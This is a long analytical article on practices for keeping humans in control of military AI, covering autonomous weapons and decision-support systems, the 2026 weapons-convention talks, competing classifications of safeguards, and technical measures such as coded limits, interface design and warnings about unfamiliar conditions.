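# Classifying practices for keeping humans in control of military AI

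## What human control of military AI means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search drone footage, identify possible targets, suggest which to strike first and, in some weapons, carry out the attack. Human control is people's ability to understand, direct and stop such a system. Governments broadly accept that people should keep this control, but they disagree over how much is enough and whether a treaty should set the amount. Armed forces, governments and researchers have drawn up long lists of measures meant to ensure human control, from limits written into software to training courses and approval forms.

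### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. An early and often-cited example is the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars. A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then crashes into it and explodes. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and may recommend targets or courses of action for people to approve or reject, but does not fire weapons itself.

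A simple targeting sequence has six steps: detect, identify, recommend, approve, strike, and assess. Real procedures have more steps and return to earlier ones, but these six are enough to show where a person is involved. Suppose an army is looking for mobile rocket launchers, and one is parked under trees beside a road.

| Step | With a decision-support system | With an autonomous weapon system |
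|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software finds a vehicle in drone footage | The weapon's own sensor finds the vehicle; a person chose the area and time beforehand |
| Identify | Software labels it a launcher; an analyst can check the label | The weapon matches it to a target profile that people set beforehand |
| Recommend | Software puts it on a list, perhaps with a suggested weapon | No recommendation goes to anyone |
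| Approve | A person accepts or rejects this target | No separate step: the person's approval came with activation |
| Strike | A crew launches a weapon and may still be able to abort | The weapon attacks; a supervisor, if there is one, may be able to stop it |
| Assess | People judge the result, often with software | People judge the result and decide whether to use the weapon again |

A person using an autonomous weapon decides on a class of targets in an area over a period of time, such as launchers in a particular valley for the next two hours, but does not decide on each individual target. With decision support, a person does decide on each target, but only after software has found, identified and ranked it. That person does not see the objects the software passed over and may not know why it flagged a particular one. The worry with autonomous weapons is therefore that nobody decides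 on the particular target, while with decision support it is that the person deciding has too little time or information to judge the target properly. In both cases, the important moment is the point of decision, when a person can still approve, change or stop a particular use of force.

Military writing often uses the term "loop" to describe a person's role. A human in the loop must act before the weapon fires, while a human on the loop watches and can override the system. The French-made Crotale air defence system automates every decision in detecting and tracking a target, but gives the operator a short time to override its choice of sensor.

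It can be hard to tell from outside which of these arrangements is in use, because inspecting a weapon that has both autonomous and manual modes will not show who made a decision. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) recounts the dispute over one such weapon, the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator performs its missions in full, but before the panel's report STM had advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes".

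### Three phrases for what people should keep

People who want binding limits use the phrase "meaningful human control". Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed it in a 2016 briefing paper for the British organisation Article 36. Their test required predictable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability afterwards. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, still uses the phrase. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during treaty talks that November, urged states to preserve such control over the use of force. The word "meaningful" sets a threshold, and some weapons may fall below it however carefully a commander uses them. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, drew that conclusion. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported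 that he called for a ban on systems whose functioning and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, and on autonomous weapons that target people.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise judgment over the use of force. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and the judgment may come well before the strike, when a commander decides whether to activate the weapon.

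People can have control over a weapon without exercising judgment, and the reverse is also possible. An operator with a working stop button who never asks whether the target is lawful has control but exercises no judgment. A commander who carefully weighs the law and then launches a weapon that nobody can recall has exercised judgment but given up control. Diplomats dealt with the difference by combining the terms, which leaves room for both camps. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the chair of the UN talks.

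"Human agency" is more a researchers' term, and the AutoPractices toolkit, a collection of practices for military AI, uses it. It shifts the question from the weapon, or from one commander's verdict, to what the people around a system are able to do. That makes it easier to apply to decision support, where a person is nearly always present and the doubt concerns what that person can contribute. It has three elements:

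1. The capacity to understand a system and foresee what it will do. The officer reviewing the vehicle under the trees needs to know, for instance, whether the software tends to mistake fuel trucks for launchers.
2. The capacity to deliberate and decide in time. Knowing about fuel trucks is no help to an officer with four seconds and a queue of thirty targets.
3. The capacity to act so as to affect the system's use. A refusal has to reach the weapon, and the officer has to be free to refuse.

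Losing any one of them makes the other two ineffective. Bode describes how this happened in air defence. As designers automated these systems, operators went from active controllers to passive supervisors, with nothing useful to do until they suddenly had to act. The systems became too complex for them to follow easily, and the time to authorise fire often shrank to a couple of seconds. Bode finds these problems among the causes of accidents, based on the downing of three airliners (in 1988, 2014 and 2020) and two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. The cases show how control can fail even with a human in or on the loop, but Bode chose them because something had gone wrong, so they give little indication of how often it fails.

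### From principles to practices

A principle is a stated goal, while a practice is an organised activity that a group of people repeats. "A human must approve every strike" is a principle, and two units could follow it with different practices. In one unit, two analysts view the raw footage separately before each approval, and either can halt the strike. The other unit approves its targets in one batch at the end of a shift.

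That looseness is one reason attention moved beyond principles. By 2023 there were already several statements of principle. A UN expert group had agreed in 2019 on the importance of "human-machine interaction". A summit in The Hague on responsible military AI had called for human oversight, and the United States had issued a political declaration under which senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of military AI. Bode observes that these texts rest on general agreement but leave unclear what quality of control they require. A defence ministry could endorse all of them without changing how its operations rooms work.

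Bode also argues that armed forces had been answering the question for decades without discussing it. In the 1960s planners concluded that human crews were too slow to stop low-flying anti-ship missiles, and engineers began to hand detection, tracking and target recognition to machines. Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun with a fully automatic mode, entered American service in the late 1970s. According to estimates that Bode cites, 89 states now operate air defence systems of some kind. Bode holds that such patterns of use define what the norm of human control means, whatever states may declare. That is perhaps too strong. A navy may accept an automatic gun pointed at incoming missiles as a special case, because the targets are objects and the ship could otherwise be sunk, and still hold that attacks on land need more human control. Even so, one must look at how people build, buy and operate the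 systems to learn how much control they have.

Some governments have begun to fund that kind of work. *Conventional weapons*, a page by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), describes Swiss support for standardised methods and test protocols to check whether weapons conform to international law. It also refers to a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on the practical elements of human control.

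### The weapons convention after November 2026

The main forum for turning the principle into law is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts followed. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them.

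In early September 2026 the expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described them to a preparatory meeting whose automatic transcript appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. They include a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and ways to reduce risk across a weapon's lifecycle, from first idea through development, purchase, testing and use to retirement. Austria's delegate told the meeting that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. The elements are not binding, but they are the most detailed statement on human control that the convention's members have accepted together.

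The convention's review conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what to do with them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, put the number of states supporting binding rules at about 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Other totals differ because they count different things. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference, which Jurist, a legal news service, describes as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The group also counts 130 supporters worldwide, which is more than the convention's membership, so that figure must include states with no vote there.

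Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria added that without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way, and that these differences could undermine the law. Supporters also fear that the weapons will spread before diplomats finish.

Russia's delegate answered in September that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that there was no convincing case for further restrictions. Russia also argued that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. The delegate called human control important for compliance with the law, but said that states should choose its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated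 Press report, says both countries take these positions because they are leading developers of these weapons and want fewer restrictions.

The conference ran past its deadline and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, followed the last night's drafting. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a text offered at about two in the morning called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The expert group now has a mandate to elaborate an instrument by consensus during 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework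 only after the drafting is over.

The new mandate keeps the verb "elaborate" from earlier mandates but asks the group to produce more. In 2021, members told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The 2023 mandate asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and the new one asks for the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both have a point, but the critics have the stronger case because, under the consensus rule, the states that removed "negotiate" in November can refuse a binding protocol in 2028.

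Until then, existing humanitarian law governs these weapons, and the convention has no protocol that specifies what human control of them requires. The talks also concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so they largely exclude software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. Control of both kinds of system therefore depends heavily on the limits each armed force chooses to build in, the approvals it requires and the steps its people follow.

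Every practice for keeping humans in control of military AI leaves a trace, such as a signature, a test report or a log entry. If an officer approves a strike on a vehicle, the log records the same name and approval whether the officer studied the footage and was free to refuse or pressed the button because the next target was waiting. The question for each listed practice is whether it alters the decision or only documents that a person was present.

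## Ways of sorting the practices

Safeguards against losing control of a military AI system can be technical, policy or procedural measures. Technical measures are features of the system or its interface, or part of its testing. Policy measures are an authority's rules or decisions about what a force may build, buy or use, and who must approve it. Procedural measures are steps people must take when they prepare to use a system, use it or review its use.

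A practice is technical, policy or procedural depending on whether the safeguard relies on a machine, an authority's rule or a person's step when it has to work. If this is unclear, it helps to ask who could remove the safeguard. An engineer can remove a technical measure by changing code or hardware, a commander or minister can remove a policy measure by signing a new order, and an operator can defeat a procedural measure by skipping it.

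Suppose the army looking for rocket launchers wants a loitering munition to attack only inside one valley. Engineers can program the boundary into the weapon so that it turns back at the edge. A commander can forbid its use outside the valley. The crew can check the coordinates against a map before each launch. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) noted in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that designers can program limits of area and time into a weapon, or its users can impose them directly.

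The order, the programmed boundary and the crew's check all aim to keep the weapon inside the valley, but they fail in different circumstances. The commander can widen the permitted area by radio when the fighting gets worse. An enemy can defeat the programmed boundary by feeding the weapon a false position. A tired crew may check one launch carefully and approve the next five with little scrutiny. Using all three measures gives more protection than issuing three separate orders, because a single decision at headquarters could cancel all the orders.

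Testing is hard to classify because people carry it out and a rule usually requires it. It counts as technical because a property of the machine protects the later user, and the testers have either confirmed that property or made the engineers fix it.

### Where the wording comes from

*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), the Center for War Studies' AutoPractices toolkit, includes an entry on risk assessment that recommends choosing technical, policy and procedural practices according to the level of risk. The entry's footnote cites an essay by Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought AI into intelligence analysis.

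Shanahan (2024), in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, twice groups measures as technical, policy and procedural. The first instance concerns ordinary weapons development. Planners use design, simulation and trials to establish the conditions in which a weapon performs acceptably, and they rely on "a mix of technical (hardware and software), policy, and procedural controls" to reduce high-risk outcomes. The second concerns safeguards for military AI, some of which the Pentagon's senior reviewers might require under Directive 3000.09. Shanahan explains only the term "technical", and only with the words "hardware and software".

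Shanahan sorted systems into five tiers of risk. At the top are weapons so dangerous that most states would want nobody to use them, such as AI that replaces human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. Below them come high-risk weapons, medium-risk weapons, decision-support systems tied directly to combat, and support systems for matters such as personnel and finance. The scheme grew out of a model by R.S. Panwar, a retired Indian lieutenant general, which participants from several countries refined in unofficial talks. The toolkit's citation therefore supports the wording and the idea of matching safeguards to risk, but not a classification of practices. Shanahan uses the phrase in the essay without introducing it, which suggests but does not establish that it was already familiar in the Pentagon.

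The definitions came a year later in the Map of Practices, an interim document from the AutoPractices project. Nadibaidze (2025), in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, grouped the project's findings under the three headings. Technical practices concern hardware, software, data and cybersecurity. Policy practices set norms and constraints, including legal ones, on how people develop and use AI systems. Procedural practices adapt things such as organisational culture, rules of engagement and special instructions to the risks of AI. Nadibaidze credited the terms to one anonymous survey response, so readers cannot tell whether they came from Shanahan's essay or from common military usage.

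The map and the later toolkit give this grouping little support. It takes up a few paragraphs and a table at the end of the map, and the toolkit does not use it to arrange its practices. Neither document reports a check on whether two people would sort the same list the same way.

Rules of engagement, the orders that define when and how a force may attack, could be classified as procedural or as policy. Nadibaidze put them under procedural practices, but they are policy if practices are sorted by who could remove the safeguard. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, explained that a fixed hierarchy governs who may request and authorise a change to the rules, and a gun crew is not free to rewrite them. The crew carries out a procedural step when the rules require it to confirm a target, which may be why Nadibaidze classified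 them as procedural.

In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues had used a simpler division between technical safeguards, such as a fail-safe mechanism, and organisational ones, such as a procedure that spreads a decision across several people. The threefold version separates the organisational safeguards into orders and how they are carried out. This distinction is useful because a ministry can adopt a two-person rule that its units do not have the staff to follow.

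### How AutoPractices made its list

The University of Southern Denmark ran the project from June 2024 with funding from the European Research Council. Its leader was Ingvild Bode, whose work on air defence described operators turning into passive supervisors. The same group had concluded in an earlier project that everyday ways of designing and using these systems were already lowering the quality of human control. The team did not expect diplomats to supply detailed rules soon, so it asked experts which practices would help.

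Between October 2024 and March 2025, the team circulated an online survey of eight optional, open questions. In several of them, it asked for a "top 3", for example of activities that help people exercise agency or of activities that damage it. Researchers also held interviews, adapting the questions to each person's expertise. In total, 49 people took part in the survey, the interviews or the workshops. They were legal, military, technical, political-ethical and civil society experts from all regions of the world.

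The team coded the replies and grouped them into eight themes:

1. AI systems should not replace human decisions, especially on the use of force.
2. People must be able to intervene.
3. Users and developers should exchange feedback.
4. Everyone involved should receive training.
5. People must keep asking political and policy questions about a system's purpose and use.
6. Testing should be extensive and continue after deployment.
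7. It should remain possible to hold people accountable.
8. Risk assessment should guide the use of AI.

The themes overlap, as Nadibaidze acknowledged. The team coded some sentences under several themes, and the map links the user interface to four. The themes also mix goals with methods. The first is a principle that a force could honour in many ways, while the fourth and sixth are activities that someone can schedule.

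In May and June 2025, 21 of the participants discussed a draft of the map at two workshops, one online and one in Odense. They also worked through a scenario about a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles. They had to choose, for example, between a swarm that selects which data its operators see and one that sends everything but with delays. They also had to decide whether an operator who recognised a harmless object that the swarm could not identify could teach the swarm to ignore such objects at once, or whether the change should go through testing first. The team then drafted the toolkit, sent it to the same 21 people for comment, revised it and published it in January 2026 with 54 entries. Armed forces already followed many of the practices for other kinds of equipment.

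This is a good way to collect ideas from people who know the field, but it cannot show which ideas work. The team invited participants for their expertise and assumed from the start that human agency should be strengthened. Survey respondents gave opinions about which activities contribute to agency, but nobody measured those effects. In the workshop scenario, participants gave their preferences and reasons, but the team did not compare operators with and without a given safeguard.

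The published documents also leave out how many people proposed each practice, so an idea from one respondent looks the same as an idea from forty. Nadibaidze withheld the number of participants in each professional group because participants might not accept the team's labels. As a result, readers cannot tell how many of the 49 participants have ever had to approve a strike.

Agreement among the participants is weak evidence too. Before collecting data, the team wrote down nine themes it expected to find. Four of the eight final themes (accountability, testing, training and not replacing humans) closely match items on that list. The team used the expected themes only as a starting point, and experts in a small field would probably have named the same things anyway.

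### Sorting by stage and by element of agency

The toolkit arranges its practices by lifecycle. It takes its model from a research group at the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body, which designed it in 2024 for defence systems. The model has nine stages:

1. Planning, before anyone starts to develop the system
2. Research and development
3. Buying the system
4. Testing, including checks that it meets its specification and suits its purpose
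5. Training people and fitting the system to its users
6. Political and strategic judgments
7. Command of the wider operation
8. Tactical use
9. Review, after which the force reuses or retires the system

The stages need not happen one after another. Five activities run through all of them: legal, ethical and policy evaluation; passing on responsibility and knowledge; training; testing and maintenance; and risk assessment. Training and testing are therefore both stages and ongoing activities. In 2018, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons set out an earlier model with six phases, from the first study to the assessment after use. The nine-stage version is more detailed and has separate stages for training and political judgment.

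The Center for War Studies also tagged each practice with the elements of human agency it is meant to support: understanding, deciding and acting. A practice can have more than one tag. Counting the entries and tags gives these totals:

| Stage | Practices | Understand | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Research and development | 7 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Procurement | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
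| Testing | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Education and training | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Political and strategic | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Command and tactical use | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Review, reuse or retirement | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cross-cutting | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 54 | 42 | 41 | 27 |

The capacity to act gets the least support. Half of the practices (27) are tagged as supporting it, compared with more than three-quarters for each of the other two elements. Of those 27, 17 belong to the first four stages, before anyone uses the system in an operation, and only three belong to the stages of use.

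These numbers are rough. One of the 54 entries, on applying risk assessments and mechanisms for human intervention, appears four times in almost the same words. The tagging is also inconsistent. The entry on training operators to use the interface includes teaching them to use intervention mechanisms but is tagged only for understanding, while the cross-cutting entry on training covers the same skill and has all three tags. More consistent tagging would probably raise the 27 slightly. One working abort button may also help an officer more than ten entries on documentation, so the counts don't measure importance.

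Sorting by stage helps anyone who has to assign work. The toolkit lists the people mainly concerned at each stage, so a procurement official can turn to three entries and ignore most of the rest. Sorting this way also shows how later practices depend on earlier ones. If nobody asked for a recall function before development, the officer watching the launcher under the trees will not have one. But a lifecycle lists two very different powers together. A designer can shape thousands of future strikes without knowing anything about them, while an officer can stop one strike, knowing that a bus has just pulled up beside the target.

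The sources disagree over whether human agency deserves more attention in the early stages or at the time of use. One AutoPractices collaborator warned that if people do not exercise agency early, "at the use stage, it might be too late". The Center for War Studies reported that some participants thought its definition of agency focused on the time of use, though most of their own answers concerned the early stages. Boulanin and colleagues objected to treating all phases as equally important, arguing that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, where people judge a specific attack.

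Both views are partly right, because early decisions determine which options an officer will have, but the officer cannot learn about the bus from them. Boulanin and colleagues have the better starting point for judging whether a practice changes a decision to use force. Early practices should count to the extent that they leave someone able to decide differently later.

Sorting by element of agency comes closest to answering that question, because it groups practices by what a person gains from them. It can reveal that a list of practices gives officers plenty of information but few ways to refuse. It does not show who has to provide the missing power, or whether that power should come from software, an order or a drill. The tags also record what each practice is meant to contribute, but not how much.

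### Sorting by what is limited, who governs and at what level

Boulanin and colleagues offered a different scheme. Their report was a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, and it drew on a workshop in June 2019 at which experts tried out fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They sorted controls by what people restrict:

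- The weapon's parameters of use. The munition over the valley may attack only launchers, for two hours, and must destroy itself if it leaves the area.
- The environment. Soldiers close the road and warn civilians to stay out.
- The interaction between people and the machine. A supervisor watches a video feed and can abort the attack.

The scheme is useful because it shows how one control can compensate for another. If an enemy is likely to jam the video link, the supervisor may be useless, so the weapon needs a narrower target type and a reliable fail-safe. A ship's crew facing many missiles at once has no time to judge each one, so the weapon and its surroundings need stricter limits. Those limits are unlikely to be enough when the targets are people, because a soldier can surrender between launch and impact. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that nearly all foreseeable uses would need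 some combination of all three types of control.

The environment category is useful because a closed road protects civilians even if the software is poor and the supervisor is asleep. Sorting measures into technical, policy and procedural ones gives road closures no category of their own. The scheme shows much less about the institutions behind the controls, such as who pays for the barriers or who may shorten the two hours.

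It also fits decision support poorly, since closing a road does not help an officer working through a list of recommended targets. Boulanin and colleagues did address such systems in another way, by arguing that a weapon that needs human approval counts as remotely controlled only if the person really deliberates about the target. If the person rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, they argued, the weapon is in effect autonomous.

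Persi Paoli and Afina, who work at the UN's disarmament research institute, sorted the practices by who governs. Strategic governance consists of international law, treaties, export controls and voluntary norms between states. "Tactical governance" happens inside a country's defence establishment, and they stressed that "tactical" does not have its usual battlefield meaning here. They described eight mechanisms: national strategies and ethical principles, research funding, procurement, military doctrine, operating procedures and logs, rules of engagement, training, and the retirement or sale of old systems.

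A defence ministry can use all eight without waiting for a new treaty, which Persi Paoli and Afina argued is hard to negotiate in the current geopolitical climate. The list also follows the documents and routines that armed forces already have, so readers can see which office would have to act. It includes a problem missing from the toolkit's four review practices: a force may sell or give an outdated AI system to a less advanced military, which then inherits any biases the system learned in its first deployment. Persi Paoli and Afina recommended retesting and retraining the system before any such transfer.

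The "tactical" class is too broad. It includes both a minister's procurement rule, which binds a contractor for years, and an operator's pre-mission check, which can lapse in an afternoon. Technical safeguards appear mainly as things a force can demand, fund or buy. Outsiders may also be unable to check any of these practices. Persi Paoli and Afina accepted that states may keep their AI doctrine secret and suggested publishing an unclassified summary. They also acknowledged that internal rules are stronger in some states than in others.

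NATO's "bowtie" model of 2026 sorts 17 methods by level: the individual, the system, the organisation and society. The societal level is the most distinctive because it includes parliamentary inquiries and public pressure, which can change how a force uses AI but are not safeguards in a machine, orders within the force or steps in an operations room. Sorting by level can also distinguish a problem with one exhausted officer from one with a headquarters that rewards speed. It helps less in choosing a remedy, because an organisation can respond to the same problem with new software, a new rule or a new drill.

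### Six practices at the stages of use

The threefold sorting is most useful when it requires breaking a practice into its parts. The toolkit's six practices for command and tactical employment, which it groups into one set, illustrate this.

| Practice | Category | Toolkit's tags |
|---|---|---|
| Limit deployment to anticipated circumstances | Policy | Understand, decide, act |
| Follow safeguards that reveal when a system is not working as planned | Technical and procedural | Decide, act |
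| Apply risk assessments and mechanisms for human intervention | Technical and procedural | Decide, act |
| Evaluate the system during use and report back to testers | Procedural | Understand, decide |
| Log the targeting process | Technical and procedural | Understand |
| Collect information during use, as aircraft black boxes do | Technical | Understand |

In the earlier example, an officer's software labelled a vehicle under the trees as a launcher. Under the first practice, the question would be whether anyone should be using the software in woodland at all, if its designers expected open desert. This is a policy measure, since a commander sets the limit on where the software is used and can extend it. Engineers could add a technical measure by making the software lock outside approved regions, but the practice as written does not require that.

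The second practice depends on both the software and the officer. The software may warn that the image is too poor for a reliable label, and the officer then has to notice the warning and set the recommendation aside. The practice fails if the designers leave out the warning or the officer does not act on it.

The third practice is the most mixed. The toolkit's examples include technical measures, such as ways to override or deactivate a system, and procedural ones, such as review by several operators or a deliberately slower pace. The practice could also count partly as policy, because political and strategic leaders should have set the risk thresholds before development. It is the only one of the six whose description includes direct ways to stop or delay a strike.

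Reporting back to testers is a procedural step, needed because some systems collect new data and retrain during deployment, so the software in use may no longer match the software that passed the tests. Logging can be technical, like the audit trails Persi Paoli and Afina wanted AI systems to generate, or procedural, like the logbook of orders they wanted operations rooms to keep. Either can fail without the other. The black box is technical, but the toolkit would also have it capture the viewpoints of the people involved, which would probably require a debriefing as well.

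Three of the six practices fit one category and three fit two. Each of the latter three combines two tasks that usually belong to different people, so anyone checking the practice has to check both. In the third practice, for example, an inspector who finds a working override button has examined only the engineers' part. A separate inspection is needed to establish whether the crew has practised using the button and has enough time to use it before the weapon fires.

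## Technical measures built into the system

Engineers can build five main safeguards into a military AI system: coded limits, an interface that shows evidence, warnings about unfamiliar conditions, controls for stopping the system, and records of what happened. They also test the system before anyone relies on it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, says that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester when a machine acts physically without human control. States broadly accept these measures in principle. According to *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025), more than 50 states have endorsed the American political declaration on military AI, which has paragraphs on user-oriented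 design, testing and safeguards against failure.

### Limits on area, time and target

A planner enters a boundary on a map, a start and end time, and a description of the permitted target. In flight, the weapon compares its position, clock and sensor readings with those values and attacks only if all three match. The planner does not have to do anything after launch. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so some of this wording may since have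 changed.

Limits on area and time are much easier to enforce than limits on target type. Engineers can state exactly what a correct position reading would be, even though an enemy can falsify the signal. A limit that allows attacks only on rocket launchers depends on the recogniser, the software that sorts objects into classes. If the recogniser labels a fuel truck as a launcher, the limit won't stop the system from attacking the truck.

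Tight limits on area and time can make up for some of this weakness. The directive distinguishes a class of targets, such as a model of tank, from a specific group, such as one formation of tanks. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch, so their crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen tanks are in view when the seeker switches on. A munition allowed to attack launchers anywhere in a valley for two hours can encounter trucks and tractors that the crew has not seen. If the crew restricts it to 300 metres of road for two minutes, it will probably encounter only what they saw there.

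Coded limits also stay the same when the situation changes. A weapon confined to one valley for two hours may still hit a bus that pulls up beside a launcher there during that time. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that a loitering munition must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires. Planners can load a no-strike zone before launch, but a ceasefire may begin while the weapon is in the air, so someone must be able to send it a new limit.

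Engineers can enforce limits through a separate monitoring program, a method called runtime assurance. The Department of Defense describes it in the guidebook as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, meaning that the same reading always produces the same response. The monitor tracks the system's behaviour and condition. When it detects an anomaly, it can raise an alert, carry out a recovery manoeuvre or shut the system down. It works even if nobody can explain how the software inside reaches its decisions, which makes it attractive for systems based on machine learning. But the department acknowledges that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. The monitor also uses computing power and needs its own testing. A ground robot can simply stop, but choosing a safe state is harder for a weapon, since a munition that is low on fuel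 has to come down somewhere.

### What an alert should tell its user

In decision support, officers rely mostly on the interface to stay informed. Software takes in sensor data, the recogniser's output and other intelligence, then selects and arranges what the officer sees. The Center for War Studies recommends showing the combination of data points that made an object a target and offering several courses of action. It also warns that priming and nudging undermine people's capacity to choose. A screen that preselected "approve" might have this effect.

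Accuracy figures are easy to misread. Suppose a recogniser finds 95% of real launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other objects, in an area where 1 object in 100 is a launcher. An officer could easily assume that each alert has a 95% chance of being right. Counting 10,000 objects shows otherwise:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
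| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 alerts, 495 are wrong, or about 84%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged object is a launcher:

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

The recogniser still classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so a test report could truthfully state 95% accuracy. Most of its alerts are wrong, though, because other objects outnumber launchers by 99 to 1. The share of wrong alerts also changes from place to place, even if the software performs identically. It would be about 32% where 1 object in 10 is a launcher and 98% where 1 in 1,000 is.

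Printing "95%" beside the vehicle would therefore mislead the officer. It would be better to tell the officer that about one in six alerts of this kind is a launcher, and where and when analysts made that estimate. A range would be better than a single number, because nobody knows exactly how many launchers an enemy has hidden. The display should also include the image and its age, the objects the recogniser most often confuses with launchers, and any evidence against the label. The officer should be able to approve, reject, wait or ask for another look.

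Another look helps most when it comes from an independent source. If a radar had the same error rates as the camera system, and its mistakes were unrelated to the camera's, a vehicle that both flagged would be a launcher about 78% of the time. Two programs that analyse the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake, so agreement between them adds much less. If an interface shows two green ticks without naming their sources, the operator can't tell which kind of agreement they represent.

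At one minute per alert, an officer would need nearly ten hours to read 590 alerts. Engineers could raise the recogniser's threshold so that it flags only closer matches. Suppose this cut the share of other vehicles wrongly flagged from 5% to 1%, but also cut the share of launchers found from 95% to 80%. The officer would then have 179 alerts, which would take about three hours to read. About 55% of them would be wrong, and the software would miss 20 launchers instead of 5. The person who sets the threshold therefore helps decide how carefully the officer can check each alert and which vehicles the officer will never see.

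The Center for War Studies favours preselecting some information to avoid overload, as long as this does not limit the choices on offer. This is difficult because anything the software leaves out might have changed the decision. One compromise is to put the most important facts on the first screen and the rest one click away, although an officer with a long queue may never open the second screen. A later section covers experiments on whether people catch more errors when they see the reasons behind a recommendation.

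### Warnings about unfamiliar conditions

A recogniser can label any image, including one unlike anything its engineers tested it on. To warn the officer using it, the system needs a record of the tested conditions and a way to compare new data with that record. Some checks are simple, such as whether the image is sharp enough or the region is on the tested list. Others use statistics to measure how unusual an image is. If an image fails a check, the software shows a warning beside its recommendation or withholds the recommendation.

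These warnings matter because AI can fail in ways that users do not expect. Browne and Bailey contrast mechanical systems, which usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, with AI that performs well in clear weather and fails in fog. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out that performance can drop sharply after changes a person would consider irrelevant. They describe a weapon trained on many landscapes, including tropical ones, but validated only in temperate parts of Europe. As engineers kept adjusting it to do well in those trials, it could get worse in the tropics.

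A warning that compares new images only with the training data would not appear in that case. It has to compare them with the conditions in which testers confirmed good performance. Those conditions are narrower than the training data, so the warning will appear more often, and officers may start to ignore it. An enemy can also build a decoy that the software does not flag as unusual. The recogniser's own confidence score is a poor substitute for a warning, because a model can give a high score to a wrong answer.

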